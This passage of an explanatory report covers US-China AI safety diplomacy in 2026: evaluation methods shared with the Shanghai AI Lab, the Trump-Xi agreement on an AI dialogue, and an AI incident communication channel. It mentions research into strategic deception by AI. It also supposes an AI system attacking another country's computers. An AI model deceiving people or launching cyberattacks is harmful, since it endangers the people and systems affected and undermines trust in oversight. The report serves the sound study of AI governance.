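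Methods also spread without formal cooperation. The Shanghai AI Lab, a founder of CnAISDA, used the British institute's evaluation software, Inspect, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. The lab was studying dangers such as strategic deception by AI and AI assistance with biological or chemical weapons. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thought its findings showed Chinese risk evaluations moving closer to American and British ones. The article still describes the Chinese work as much less mature.

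The United States and China have also resumed discussing AI. Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start talks between their governments, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). In early September, Chen (2026) reported in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the American side. These were to be the first official talks devoted only to AI since Trump returned to office.

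At the end of Xi's visit to Washington later that month, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The quotations in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) show that their statements are almost identical, except that the Americans wrote "super intelligence" where the Chinese wrote "AI". Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported that the next round would be in November.

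The channel could be useful if, for example, an AI system made by a company in one country attacked computers in the other, and the first country's government wanted to explain that it had not ordered the attack. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough, or what each government would have to tell the other.

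So the American government wanted to counter authoritarian influence through the network but was also willing to set up a permanent AI dialogue with Beijing. China as such was not the obstacle in 2026, and probably not in 2024 either, when the Biden administration held its talks in Geneva. Neither administration has offered the Chinese government shared technical work, which is the network's purpose. The dialogue only requires the two sides to exchange views and warn each other.

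The people in charge of the new talks fit this pattern. Security officials and diplomats had led the American side in Geneva. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, the two countries' trade negotiators did most of the coordination in 2026, and the talks were likely to lean towards trade and export controls. The announced terms give no role to CnAISDA or the American centre.

That may limit what the talks can achieve. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog* argues that without agencies that can evaluate models and define thresholds, an agreement between leaders produces "a channel rather than a process". The Geneva talks had a related problem. MacCarthy and Schonander called them a mismatch because the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy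 officials. CnAISDA's founders could supply the Chinese experts who were missing in Geneva if both governments let the two countries' testers talk to each other.
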